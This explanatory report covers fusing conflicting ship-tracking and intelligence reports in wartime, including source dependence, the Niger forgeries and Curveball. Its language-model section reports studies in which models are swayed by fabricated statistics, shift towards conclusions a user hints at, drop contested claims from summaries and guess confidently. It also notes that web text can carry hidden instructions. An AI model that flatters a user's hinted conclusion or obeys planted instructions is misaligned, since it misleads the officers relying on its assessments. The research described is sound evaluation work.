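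Trusting some sources more than others is more useful at sea. *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* (2025) describes software that estimates how trustworthy each participant in a detection-sharing network is and gives less weight to those it rates as untrustworthy. In one test, attackers took over two participants and inserted false objects, and the trust estimates reduced the damage. But coordinated attackers can confirm one another's false objects, and the software may not detect these unless it has high trust estimates for some of the participants that report nothing there. An attacker may also falsify the record of which area a sensor covered, so a fusion program needs to protect its coverage records as carefully as its detections.

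An attacker doesn't always need to compromise many sources. According to *SoK* (2025), a review of attacks on sensors, the basic way to defeat a fusion system is to attack the one sensor that decides the result. In the tanker example, the registry check decided the result.

### What each method needs

| Method | Where it suits | What it needs | What war takes away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | Small random errors in reports of the same ship | Honest sources and a correct match | Spoofing makes errors large and gives many ships the same one |
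| Outlier rejection | Occasional bad reports on a good track | A trustworthy starting position and an independent check on movement | False tracks can last for days, and a drift can stay under the limit |
| Bayes' rule | A few rival explanations for one ship | Priors, likelihoods and a complete list | Base rates change within days, and forgers adapt to the checks |
| Dempster–Shafer theory | Partial reports with no sensible prior | Separate sources and a reliability figure for each | Reliability changes without notice |
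| Interval fusion | Several measurements of one position at the same time | A limit on the number of false sources, usually below a half or a third | Silence and withheld images leave too few sources |

Interval fusion offers the strongest guarantee but is the hardest to use in a place like the Strait of Hormuz in 2026. A commercial analyst there might have one AIS track, an hours-old radio detection and no recent image, which are too few sources to outnumber a false one. The method better suits a navy with radar, aircraft and its own ships in the area.

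For most analysts, Bayes' rule with several sets of priors is the better default, because it works with whatever evidence arrives and shows which conclusions depend on guesses. A weighted average is better once the evidence strongly supports a single ship and a single position. Dempster–Shafer theory is most useful when an analyst can judge how far to trust a source but has no basis for a prior, provided the program shows the conflict between sources instead of removing it by normalization.

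## When do several agreeing sources count as one?

Five ship-tracking sites may show a tanker in the same place because they all bought the position from one company, which picked it up from one radio broadcast. If the broadcast is false, all five sites are wrong, so together they are no better evidence than a single report. Source dependence is the degree to which reports share an origin or a cause of error. The more dependent reports are, the fewer separate reports they count as.

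The test for dependence is whether the sources would still have agreed if the claim had been false. Agreement alone doesn't prove dependence, because accurate sources also agree.

### How one error becomes several reports

The platforms that showed the fake tanker *Khat Shekan* probably all displayed the same messages, so its appearance on a second map added almost no evidence that it existed. gCaptain reported that the ship had no IMO number and no Equasis entry, but these two signs that it was fake count as one, because Equasis identifies ships by IMO number.

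Whether reports count separately can also depend on what the analyst wants to know. If three companies' antennas near the strait had each picked up the *Khat Shekan*'s signal, that would be good evidence that somebody was transmitting by radio rather than just feeding false data to a website. But all three would have received the same message, so they would count as one report that a tanker was there.

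Sources with different owners and instruments can share a physical cause of error. A spoofing transmitter that falsifies ships' positions and clocks can also shift the reported positions of nearby aircraft, which broadcast coordinates from their own GNSS receivers. A program that checked the ships' positions against the aircraft's might then find that they agreed, although both were wrong. Two ships' position errors are mostly unrelated in peacetime but become nearly identical when the transmitter switches on, so a program can't measure the correlation once and keep using it.

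### An invented quotation

On the morning of 5 August 2026, an X account in India claimed that Ahmad Vahidi, the commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, had vowed that Iran would pursue nuclear weapons for as long as the United States and Israel had them. There is no evidence that Vahidi said this.

Stephen N R's *From India to Israel to US* traces the quotation using a New York Times review. A second Indian account repeated it about two hours later. Mossad Commentary, an Israeli account with no known link to the intelligence agency, and Israel's Channel 14 then circulated it. Within hours Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu cited it in a speech. The American ambassador to the United Nations and a US senator shared it, and Fox News discussed it on air before admitting the error.

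The claim still rested on one anonymous post. ynet's *How a fake Iranian nuclear quote reached Netanyahu* reports that it returned to India with the apparent backing of "Israeli media", although Channel 14's Hebrew service had never reported it. The *Tehran Times* published a denial, but this is weak evidence because the newspaper had posted a forged satellite picture earlier in the war. ynet's search is better evidence against the claim, as it found no speech, video or transcript, and no report from an Iranian or major international news agency.

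A source that repeats a claim adds evidence only if it would have been less likely to do so if the claim were false. A news agency that obtained a recording before publishing would add a great deal of evidence, while an account that reposts whatever suits its politics adds almost none, however large its audience.

### Forged papers and a prolific defector

Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American agencies received several reports that Iraq was seeking uranium from Niger. The Los Angeles Times article *Niger Uranium Rumors Wouldn't Die* concludes that these reports rested on forged documents that Rocco Martino, a former Italian spy, was trying to sell. A foreign intelligence service told the CIA about a deal in October 2001 and sent the text of the supposed contract in February 2002. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency issued its own report a week later, and the CIA issued another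 in March, again based on the foreign service's information. In October an Italian journalist gave copies of Martino's documents to the US embassy in Rome, which passed them into American channels. One American official described the reports as "the same bad information coming in different doors".

A detail shared by two reports can mean that both are true or that one derives from the other. One such match misled American analysts, who were impressed that the contract fitted earlier intelligence about an Iraqi ambassador's trip to Niger in 1999. French intelligence noticed that the CIA's questions, about 500 tons of uranium and a 1999 meeting, matched the papers Martino was selling, which its technicians judged to be forged. A shared mistake points more clearly to copying, since two honest witnesses would rarely make the same one.

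One report in the series may have had a separate origin. In November 2002 a West African businessman told a US Navy investigator by phone that 20 barrels of Niger's uranium were waiting in Benin for shipment to Iraq. An American attaché who visited the warehouse saw what appeared to be bales of cotton. Independent reports can also be false, but they are less likely to contain the same error.

The American estimate that Iraq had mobile biological weapons plants looked better supported than it was. According to a presidential commission's report, the October 2002 estimate cited multiple sources, but one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, had supplied about 100 reports and two other sources had supplied one each. The estimate also drew on a report from a man the Defense Intelligence Agency had already declared a fabricator, and Curveball proved to be one as well.

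Secrecy made it harder to spot when one source had been counted as several. Jehl (2004), in *Stung by Exiles' Role, C.I.A. Orders a Shift in Procedures*, reported that a CIA review had found single sources described in several different ways, which could make an analyst believe that a second source had confirmed the first.

### What k reports are worth

If analysts know how strongly the errors are related, they can calculate what dependent reports are worth. Let k sensors estimate a ship's position along a coast, each with a normally distributed error of variance σ², and let the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The variance of the average is

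σ² × [1 + (k − 1)ρ] ÷ k

The average of n independent reports would have variance σ² ÷ n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent reports that the k dependent ones are worth:

n = k ÷ [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

Five reports with a correlation of 0.8 count as about 1.2 independent reports: 5 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.8). Adding more reports barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which is 1.25 here. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) credits this result to Clemen and Winkler.

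Counting copies of one report as independent can greatly inflate an analyst's confidence. Suppose an analyst sees a 10 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that a tanker has slipped through a blockade, and each report is four times as likely if the tanker got through as if it didn't. By Bayes' rule, five independent reports multiply the odds by 4 five times, giving odds of 1,024 to 9, or 99 percent. Five copies of one report multiply the odds by 4 only once, giving odds of 4 to 9, or 31 percent. If the reports are partly correlated, the multiplier is 4 to the power n, where n is the effective number of independent reports.

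| Correlation between errors | Five reports are worth | Chance that the tanker got through |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 99% |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 84% |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 53% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 37% |
| 1 | 1 | 31% |

Even if the correlation between the reports is only 0.2, the chance that the tanker did not get through is about one in six, compared with one in a hundred if the reports are independent.

The formula is exact for normally distributed errors but slightly overstates the worth of yes-or-no reports. Shao and colleagues calculated exactly what three agreeing yes-or-no reports from one source are worth when each is 65 percent reliable. At a correlation of 0.3, they are worth 1.70 independent reports, while the formula gives 1.88. At 0.6, they are worth 1.27, while the formula gives 1.36.

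### Combining reports when nobody knows the correlation

Covariance intersection combines position estimates without any assumption about how their errors are related. The usual weighted average adds up the sources' information, meaning 1 divided by each variance. Covariance intersection takes a weighted mean of the information instead:

1 ÷ combined variance = w ÷ σ₁² + (1 − w) ÷ σ₂²

In covariance intersection, the analyst can choose any weight w between 0 and 1, and usually picks the one that gives the most precise result. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) gives the example of two estimates that each have variance 1. Ordinary fusion gives a variance of 0.5, which is unjustified if one estimate is a copy of the other. Covariance intersection gives 1 for any w.

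Covariance intersection loses information when the sources really are independent. Two independent sources with typical errors of 0.5 kilometres together locate a ship to within about 0.35 kilometres, but the method still reports 0.5. With five such sources the combined error is 0.22 kilometres, so a patrol that relied on the reported 0.5 would search an area five times larger than necessary. *State Estimation* (2026) also criticises the method for treating all data as totally correlated and being unable to use independent information.

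The loss is smaller when the sources are precise in different directions. Say one source has a typical error of 0.2 kilometres north–south and 2 kilometres east–west, and the other has the reverse. Covariance intersection gives an error of about 0.28 kilometres in each direction, compared with 0.20 if the program assumes the sources are independent.

Covariance intersection's guarantee also requires each source's stated error to be accurate. If a ship's broadcast position is false, the method can still place the ship in empty water, as a weighted average can.

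The cautious rule does a similar job for belief functions. The AIS feed from the earlier example has a weight of 0.6 on "there" and 0.4 on "unknown". If two sites show the feed, Dempster's rule multiplies the "unknown" weights, which leaves 0.16 unknown and raises belief to 0.84. The cautious rule keeps the smaller of the two "unknown" weights, so belief stays at 0.6. *Conflict management in information fusion with belief functions* (2017) explains that combining two identical dependent reports has to return the same belief.

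The choice of rule can reverse a conclusion. When Dempster's rule combined one such feed with a radar image of empty water, the result was 0.78 for "not there" and 0.13 for "there". If three sites resell the feed and the program counts each one separately, the same rule gives 0.37 for "not there" and 0.59 for "there". A program that first merged the three sites with the cautious rule would get the same result as with the single feed.

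The cautious rule wastes evidence when the sites have separate receivers that fail at different times. It also does not protect against lies, since *Evidential Information Fusion on Possibilistic Structure* (2026) lists it as a rule for cases where all sources are reliable.

*Combining partially independent belief functions* (2015) proposes a compromise for sources whose dependence is partly known. Its rule moves from the cautious rule towards Dempster-style multiplication as the estimated independence of the sources increases. For two sites judged half independent, a plain average of the two results above would be 0.72. The paper tests the rule only on randomly generated beliefs, so its value for real sources is unproven.

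A similar method works for positions. If an analyst knows that four-fifths of the variance of each source's 0.5-kilometre error is independent, only the remaining fifth can be shared. Combining two such sources locates the ship to within about 0.39 kilometres, even if that fifth is identical in both. *Dual Approach to Inverse Covariance Intersection Fusion* (Ajgl and Straka, 2024) describes fusion without knowledge of correlation as mature, but fusion with partial knowledge as still an active research area.

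### The opposite mistake

Discarding partly independent reports is also an error. If the five reports about the blockade were independent and the analyst counted them as one, the estimate would be 31 percent instead of 99 percent.

Shao and colleagues calculated how much error each mistake causes when two sources each issue three yes-or-no reports, all 65 percent reliable. The figures below are average squared differences between each rule's probability and the exact one, so 0 is perfect and 0.04 corresponds to a typical error of 20 percentage points.

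| Rule | Correlation 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count every report | 0 | 0.0092 | 0.0209 | 0.0296 |
| Count only each source's first report | 0.0447 | 0.0235 | 0.0117 | 0 |
| Count each source's majority answer once | 0.0188 | 0.0052 | 0.0012 | 0 |

At correlations of 0 and 0.3, keeping only the first report from each source does worse than counting every report. The majority rule, which takes what most of a source's reports say and counts it once, does better than keeping the first report at every level below full dependence because it uses all the reports to work out what the source observed. At 0.3 and above, it also does better than counting every report. A ship-tracking program could apply this rule to garbled copies of one broadcast by taking the position that most copies show and counting it as one report.

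### Records of origin

A program can't estimate dependence unless it stores where each report came from.

| Record | Dependence it can reveal | Example |
|---|---|---|
| First origin, and everyone who passed the report on | Copies under different names | The Niger reports |
| Sensor, such as the antenna or satellite | Several sites that resell one feed | A fake ship on several maps |
| Physical cause of possible error, such as reliance on GNSS | Separate instruments that fail together | Ships and aircraft near a spoofing transmitter |
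| Time of collection, apart from time of publication | Old data that returns as new, and the order of copying | A relay that resends an AIS message with a new timestamp |

With these records, and later confirmation of what was true, a program can count how often two sources are wrong together. For yes-or-no reports from two sources with the same error rate e, the correlation is

ρ = (share of cases in which both are wrong − e²) ÷ [e × (1 − e)]

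If two sources are each wrong in 10 percent of 200 checked cases and their errors are independent, both should be wrong in about two cases. If both are wrong in 15, the correlation between their errors is (0.075 − 0.01) ÷ 0.09, or about 0.72. Few analysts in a war have 200 checked cases, and a new jammer could make the figure out of date overnight.

Records of origin also let a program withdraw conclusions when a source is discredited. The DIA issued its warning about the fabricator in May 2002, but according to Jehl nobody linked it electronically to his earlier reports. His claims therefore reached both the October estimate and Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech to the UN. A program that stored the links could have found and recalculated every estimate that used his claims.

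Some origins stay secret, however. In February 2003, according to a declassified paper on the US Justice Department's website, American officials told the UN's nuclear agency that two streams of reporting pointed to Niger, but that they could not confirm the reports. Prime Minister Tony Blair insisted that Britain's evidence did not come from the forged documents (Carnegie Endowment, 2004), and a British parliamentary report called the analysis credible. But Britain refused to show the CIA its raw intelligence, and Martino told an Italian newspaper that Italy's spy service had sent the dossier to London. An analyst who can't see the origin can calculate the result twice, once counting the British claim as a separate source and once as a copy, and check whether the conclusion changes.

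## How do language models handle contradictory or planted reports?

Some ship-tracking products now use language models to turn alerts and reports into written assessments. Windward's *MAI Expert™* describes a product of the same name in which the company's other models do the screening, detection and risk assessment, and the language model adds an optional summary that explains the result. Windward also promises recommendations, and advises users to review and validate them.

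Windward's *Decision-Grade Intelligence for the Fight at Sea* offers the same agent to officers on warships, with "instant answers on vessel identity, intent, and threat level". A database may list a ship's identity, but neither a database nor a gap in the ship's AIS track reveals its intent.

In an account reposted as HKU SPACE's *From isolated alerts to contextual intelligence*, the agent also collects weather, news and alert data about a ship's odd behaviour and drafts a risk assessment. A planted claim, such as the invented quotation from the commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, can enter through the news.

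None of the experiments below used war reporting or ship data. They are still relevant because MAI Expert runs on general-purpose models, which Windward accesses through an Amazon service and supplies with its own maritime data, according to Maritime Professional's *Windward Launches Generative AI Solution*. MAI Expert probably shares the weaknesses common to such models unless Windward has corrected them. The company said the agent saves an average of 20 minutes per ship screening, some of which an analyst would have spent reading the sources.

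### Impossible statistics

Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, gave six language models a made-up workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a number, such as the share of customers a company keeps. Over more than a million trials, they varied how one source, an analyst, backed up an estimate: with no support, a plausible method, the same method with valid statistics, the same method with impossible statistics, or irrelevant technical jargon.

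In one case, the impossible statistic was a 95 percent confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide, from a sample of 2,400. For a share of 75 percent, the usual formula gives

width = 2 × 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 2,400) ≈ 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points

so the analyst's interval was almost 60 times too narrow. An honest interval that narrow would need a sample of about eight million.

When the models reviewed this claim alone, each identified the flaw at least 95 percent of the time. They did worse on subtler fabrications, and no model recognised an impossibly small p-value more than 23 percent of the time. The models also criticised every valid claim they reviewed, so Pradhan and Goley counted only answers that named the specific flaw.

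The models performed much worse when they had to combine the four sources into one estimate. Pradhan and Goley measured the analyst's influence as

influence = (model's estimate − average of the others) ÷ (analyst's estimate − average of the others)

An influence of 0 means that the model followed the other sources, and 1 means that it adopted the analyst's number. When the analyst disagreed with all three other sources, fabricated statistics added about 74 percent as much influence as valid ones. A sound method reasonably gets some weight, but impossible numbers should add nothing. Bare claims and irrelevant jargon had little influence.

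In one trial, the other sources put customer retention at about 82 percent, while the analyst put it at 49 percent with an impossibly narrow interval. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the interval suspicious in its written reasoning but still settled on 52 to 55 percent, an influence of 0.8 to 0.9. The five models whose reasoning was available questioned the narrow interval in 12 to 29 percent of trials, and even then they usually endorsed the analyst.

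Pradhan and Goley also tried warnings. The table shows the analyst's influence with fabricated statistics, followed by its influence with valid ones.

| Model | No warning | Told to check that the numbers are consistent | Given a checklist of the exact flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67, 0.68 | 0.43, 0.63 | 0.28, 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64, 0.72 | 0.49, 0.55 | 0.19, 0.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.35, 0.37 | 0.38, 0.52 |
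| GPT-5.4 | 0.48, 0.58 | 0.29, 0.43 | 0.26, 0.54 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.65, 0.71 | 0.46, 0.55 | 0.70, 0.81 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24, 0.24 | 0.20, 0.20 | 0.36, 0.48 |

The paper concludes that warnings made the models distrust everything and did not help them tell good statistics from bad. This fits the ordinary warning, except in Opus 4.5, but is a little too strong for the checklist, which widened the gap between valid and fabricated statistics in all six models. But the checklist also made valid statistics much less influential in Opus and Sonnet, and it works only for someone who already knows what the forgery looks like.

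The failure seems to arise when the sources appear together. In two of the models, a simple classifier could use the model's internal activity to tell valid statistics from impossible ones when a claim appeared alone, but it did little better than chance when the prompt contained four sources. Pradhan and Goley suggest that published statistics are nearly always consistent, so training gives a model little reason to check them.

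This result probably carries over to planted reports that look like analysis, such as a post giving a tanker's position to the nearest metre with "98 percent confidence". The analyst's presentation mattered most when no other source agreed, as is often the case with a planted report, and hardly at all when most sources agreed. The 74 percent figure is less likely to carry over, because it comes from business and health estimates and from models that already have successors. The experiment also doesn't cover invented quotations or pictures, which contain no statistics to check.

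### When "count each source once" makes answers worse

Analysts worried about double counting can tell a model to count each source only once. Shao and colleagues tested that instruction on 2,976 puzzles like those described earlier, in which two sources each issue three yes-or-no reports. The prompt stated the starting probability, the reliability and the correlation between reports from the same source, so a program could calculate the exact answer.

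When not told which reports to use, Claude Opus 5.5 came within 0.001 of the exact probability in all but two of the puzzles, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in all but one. When told to use only each source's earliest report, both models obeyed every time, and their answers got worse wherever the reports were not copies. When all the reports were independent, the average squared error rose from almost zero to 0.044, which is the error that following the instruction exactly would produce.

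The same instruction had different effects on weaker models. Claude Haiku 5.5 tended to count repeated reports too heavily, so the instruction reduced its average squared error by 0.030 when the reports were copies but raised it by 0.030 when they were independent. GPT-6 Luna mostly repeated the starting probability. The instruction reduced its error on independent reports by 0.014, even though Luna almost never gave the answer the rule required unless that answer was the starting probability. Checking whether a model follows a rule therefore doesn't show whether the rule improves its answers.

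A milder note worked better for the strong models. It told them that a copy or rewording adds nothing, while other reports from the same source add an amount that depends on how they arose. This note never raised the error by more than 0.0002 across the four models and four levels of dependence. Opus and Sol also treated a paraphrase almost the same as a verbatim copy, which matters online because people often reword what they repost.

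The puzzles gave the models information that an analyst in a war zone rarely has, including which reports shared a source. In a follow-up with 998 of the puzzles, Shao and colleagues replaced the exact correlation with a verbal description. Opus then matched the exact answer in 319 puzzles and Sol in 435, whereas both had matched all 998 before. Some of that fall was unavoidable, since nobody can calculate an exact figure from a verbal description. Although the same arithmetic applies to war reporting, the near-perfect scores do not carry over because the hard part there is estimating how dependent the reports are.

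A blanket rule to count each publisher once would probably do harm here too. If UKMTO passes on sightings from three different ships, an error in one report isn't necessarily in the others, but a model following the rule would discard two of them.

### Newer reports and better sources

A model also has to choose between a newer report and a more reliable one. Carletti, Phillips and colleagues (2026) tested this on seven small open-weight models in *When Text and Numbers Disagree*. Each model received a written summary and a series of 16 readings that pointed to opposite forecasts, only one of which was right. The models followed the newer source more consistently than they avoided a source marked as corrupted. Their answers also depended on which source came last in the prompt. Some followed an outside forecast even when it contradicted the observations it was supposedly based on.

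In this test the newer source was always right, so following it was correct. In a war the newest report may be the least checked, and anyone spreading a false claim can post it again to make it the newest. Publication time is also a poor guide, because a satellite image held back for two weeks may be published after an AIS track but show an earlier situation. The finding about outside forecasts is relevant to a product that shows a model both a vendor's risk score and the underlying ship track.

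Larger models vary more in how they handle conflicting reports. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, gave 13 models 500 scenarios with conflicting reports. In some, they swapped the track records of two sources that supported opposite answers, then measured how much the share of each answer changed. A change of 100 percentage points means that the model always sided with the source with the better record, and 0 means that the record made no difference. They measured the effects of independent evidence and of more recent events similarly. The table shows six of the models.

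| Model | Identified the better record | Effect of track record | Effect of independent evidence | Effect of more recent events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points | 1 | 100 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 | 27 | 87 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 | 18 | 58 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 | 55 | 25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 | 70 | 68 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 | 0.4 | 44 |

All six models could identify the source with the better record, but that record made no difference to Qwen3.8-27B's choice. GPT-5.4 and Qwen clearly show the preference for recency that Carletti and colleagues found in small models. In the other four, track record mattered at least as much as recency. These scenarios had no single right answer, so a low number isn't automatically a mistake, but two analysts could give the same file to different models and get opposite assessments. When Zhang and colleagues added a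 trusted report that settled the matter, all six models were right at least 96 percent of the time. The differences between models therefore matter most when nothing has been verified, as is common in a war zone.

An explicit rule for weighing evidence raised the effect of track record by 39 and 47 points in two Qwen models. This is more encouraging than the results of the warnings, perhaps because the rule specified how to use information the models had already recognised. But an adversary who has built up a good track record can more easily fool a model that follows track records closely.

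### Disagreement that disappears from the summary

A summary can cite a real source for every sentence and still omit that other sources disagree. Many automatic checks would miss this, because they accept a claim if any document supports it. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) breaks an answer into separate claims and compares each one with every document. Its main score is the share of claims that some documents support and others contradict. The method correctly identified whether a claim was contested in 93 percent of 2,293 test cases.

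Three models then answered 100 questions with documents on both sides. Between 51 and 54 percent of the claims in their answers were contested. Asking for a more balanced answer lowered that share by at most two percentage points, and the strongest such request raised it by two points in Qwen3-32B.

Some of these questions were matters of opinion, such as whether endless scrolling is good web design, while a ship's position is a matter of fact. A contested claim can also be reasonable if most of the evidence supports it. Still, the result suggests that asking for balance won't reliably bring out disagreement in an intelligence summary. Counting documents could also mislead, because the score would treat five websites that show the same false signal as five documents.

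The way a user words a request can also change the answer. In *Intelligence Without Integrity*, Allen and Peterson (2026) asked 14 models to analyse simulated data on prices at 50 hospitals, some of which had merged. The data had a known correct result. When the prompt hinted at the conclusion the user wanted, models shifted towards it although the data were the same. The models that were most accurate without hints often shifted most.

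That experiment used statistical data in a research setting, but the same risk could arise in a naval one. An officer who asks for "the evidence that this tanker broke the blockade" has already hinted at an answer. The officer could also ask for the evidence that it did not, then compare the two drafts. If the drafts reach different conclusions from the same evidence, neither is a safe basis for a decision.

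### Stated confidence and guessing

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested how well 11 models from 2024 and 2025 judged their own accuracy. They preregistered their main analyses. Across six sets of questions, the models were 88 percent confident in their answers on average and right 79 percent of the time.

The models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. In one test, they guessed a person's age at death from sex and current age, then estimated the chance that the guess was within a given number of years. For a margin of one year, their average confidence was 34 percent, but the true chance was about 10 percent. Over the whole test, models trained to reason at length judged their own accuracy much better, with an average confidence of 53.5 percent and an average score of 54.2 percent. Ordinary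 chat models averaged 66.5 percent confidence and scored 52.8 percent.

Newer models may be better calibrated, but questions about ships in a war zone are usually hard, and the sources may be deceptive, which nobody tested here. A "90 percent" in a model's assessment should therefore not count as a measured probability until someone has compared such figures with outcomes.

More recent figures exist for guessing. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, asks factual questions and lets a model decline to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as

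rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

This rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get fully right. The best scorer, Claude Fable 5.2, answered 79 percent of the questions correctly. Its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, was 67, so about 12 percent of all its answers were wrong. That implies a rate of roughly 57 percent (12 ÷ 21).

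OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a guessing rate of 59 percent at its highest effort setting, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5's rate was 50 percent, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 models guessed far less. Huxiu's *谷歌发布Gemini 4 Carbon并登顶Artificial Analysis智能指数，Alphabet三季度自由现金流为负* (2026) gives 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon and 11 percent for its successor, Carbon. At medium effort, Carbon's rate was also 4 percent.

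| Model and effort setting | Guessing rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | about 57% (calculated from its scores) |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 4% |

In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate was 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92 percent for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The firm changed its questions in October, so Astra's later rate of 59 percent doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI's models got worse.

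The test measures what models recall without documents, while a ship-tracking agent usually has a database to consult. It is most relevant when the database has no answer. For example, if an analyst asks who owns a tanker that no register lists, a model that guesses might name a plausible company. A low rate of wrong answers is not enough by itself, because a model that declined every question would score zero.

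### Should statistics do the combining?

Windward says it keeps its language model out of detection and risk scoring. Designers could handle conflicting reports in the same way, with a program that calculates a probability from the evidence using an explicit method such as Bayes' rule and a language model that explains the result. The order of the reports, the wording of the request and the style of a source would then not affect the probability. An analyst could also change an assumption and recalculate.

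Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol solved nearly all of Shao and colleagues' puzzles exactly, so the best models may not need a program's help. But the prompts contained every number the calculation required, and a short program could do the same work with less computation. Without those numbers, both the program and the model depend on guesses about how reliable the reports are and how much they depend on one another. The program's guesses are at least written out where someone can dispute them.

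Statistical methods can also be worse than a language model at resisting false precision. Suppose a radar contact with a typical error of 0.5 kilometres disagrees with a planted report 60 kilometres away that claims an error of 0.01 kilometres. A weighted average gives the planted report 2,500 times as much weight, which puts the combined position within 25 metres of the false one. The language models in Pradhan and Goley's experiment gave the other sources at least some weight. The program should therefore base each source's error on its past performance, never on the report itself.

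The program also needs news stories and posts converted into entries that record the claim, the time and the original source. A language model is the obvious tool for large volumes of text, but its mistakes go straight into the calculation. Text from the web can also contain hidden instructions to the model, so the software must treat everything it collects as evidence and never follow instructions in it.

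Pradhan and Goley found that models recognised fabrications better when they read reports one at a time, which suggests using that approach at this stage. The models also criticised every valid claim, so their general complaints would make a poor filter. It would be better to have the model extract the sample size and the interval, and have a program check whether they are compatible.

The explanation also needs checking, because a summary can include a correct probability but leave out the main objection or sound too certain. The program could insert its own numbers into the text, and a check like ConflictScore could flag contested claims if the software first merges copies of the same report. Liu and colleagues found that models answered a general question set more truthfully after receiving this kind of feedback.

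Language models may be more useful for suggesting explanations that are missing from the program's list. A model trained on reports of data faults like the one in Amsterdam might suggest a similar fault, and an analyst could then add it to the list and recalculate. None of these experiments tested models in that role.

The best way to test any such system is on past cases with known outcomes. Shao and colleagues recommend running a model on the same cases with and without an instruction, then comparing the squared differences between its probabilities and the outcomes. Their full set of tests cost between 43 cents and 80 dollars for each of the four commercial models. Confirming the outcomes of enough cases involving ships in a war zone would cost far more.

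## How should a system state its uncertainty?

In the earlier tanker example, Bayes' rule gave an 81 percent chance that no ship was behind the track. A map that showed only "81%" next to a dot would omit most of what a user needs to judge that figure. A ship-tracking system has to state how probable a claim is, how good the evidence is, whether the sources conflict, and how old the data are. Displays often merge these into one "confidence" score or colour.

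The same confidence score can describe very different situations. Suppose a display shows 70 percent confidence that a tanker is at an oil terminal.

| What might lie behind the 70 percent | What would help |
|---|---|
| A fresh radar image shows a hull at the berth, but two similar tankers were nearby | A sharper image |
| Nobody has seen this tanker, but 70 percent of its owner's ships load there | Any sighting at all |
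| An AIS track puts it at the terminal, and a weaker report puts it at sea | A check on both sources |
| A patrol saw it there 12 hours ago | A newer sighting |

If a tanker has a 3 percent chance of leaving in any given hour, the chance that it is still there 12 hours after a sighting is 0.97¹², or about 69 percent.

Labels in words, such as "corroborated" for a spoofing zone, can hide as much as numbers do.

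### Letters for sources, numbers for reports

NATO grades raw reports with the Admiralty Code, a scheme of letters and numbers that the British Admiralty's naval intelligence division developed during the Second World War. Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, asked 37 US Army captains how likely a report with each grade was to be true. The table gives their average answers.

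| Source | Meaning | Chance of truth | Report | Meaning | Chance of truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 86% | 1 | Confirmed by other sources | 93% |
| B | Usually reliable | 73% | 2 | Probably true | 79% |
| C | Fairly reliable | 57% | 3 | Possibly true | 61% |
| D | Not usually reliable | 36% | 4 | Doubtfully true | 38% |
| E | Unreliable | 18% | 5 | Improbable | 21% |
| F | Cannot be judged | – | 6 | Cannot be judged | – |

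In the Admiralty code, F means that a source's reliability cannot be judged, and 6 means that the truth of a report cannot be judged. Software that treated F as the lowest grade would wrongly rank a new source below one known to be unreliable, which is graded E.

Ship broadcasts fit the code badly because each one has more than one source. A data company may have a good record of passing on the messages it receives, while the ship that sent a given message has no record. If an analyst rates the message B because of the company's record, a false position will look trustworthy.

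Grade 1 has a different problem. Samet noticed that several sources might confirm one another by repeating the same improbable story. The fake tanker *Khat Shekan* appeared on several maps at once, so a careless grader could have marked it "confirmed by other sources".

### How people read the grades

Captains who had nearly finished a military intelligence course did the same tasks in two sessions, two weeks apart. In one task, the enemy was certain to attack one of two camps, and the captains had one report naming each. The reports differed only in their grades, such as A3 for one and C1 for the other. The captains chose the report with the better number 72 percent of the time in the first session and 78 percent in the second.

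They also gave a probability to each combination of letter and number, averaging 38 percent for an improbable report from a completely reliable source (A5) and 75 percent for a confirmed report from an unreliable source (E1).

The captains largely agreed on the order of the grades, but not on what each one meant. Depending on the captain, "possibly true" and "fairly reliable" could each mean anything from 40 to 80 percent. Individual captains also contradicted themselves between tasks, for example by choosing an A3 report over a C1 report and then giving A3 the lower probability. By a later count, about a third of the comparisons were ambiguous or inconsistent in this way.

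In practice, the letter for a source's reliability and the number for a report's credibility often match. Samet cites an army field exercise in which 87 percent of the grades were matching pairs, from A1 and B2 down to F6, and 74 percent were B2. Samet proposed replacing the pair with one probability that the report is true, and keeping the source's record separately to guide later collection.

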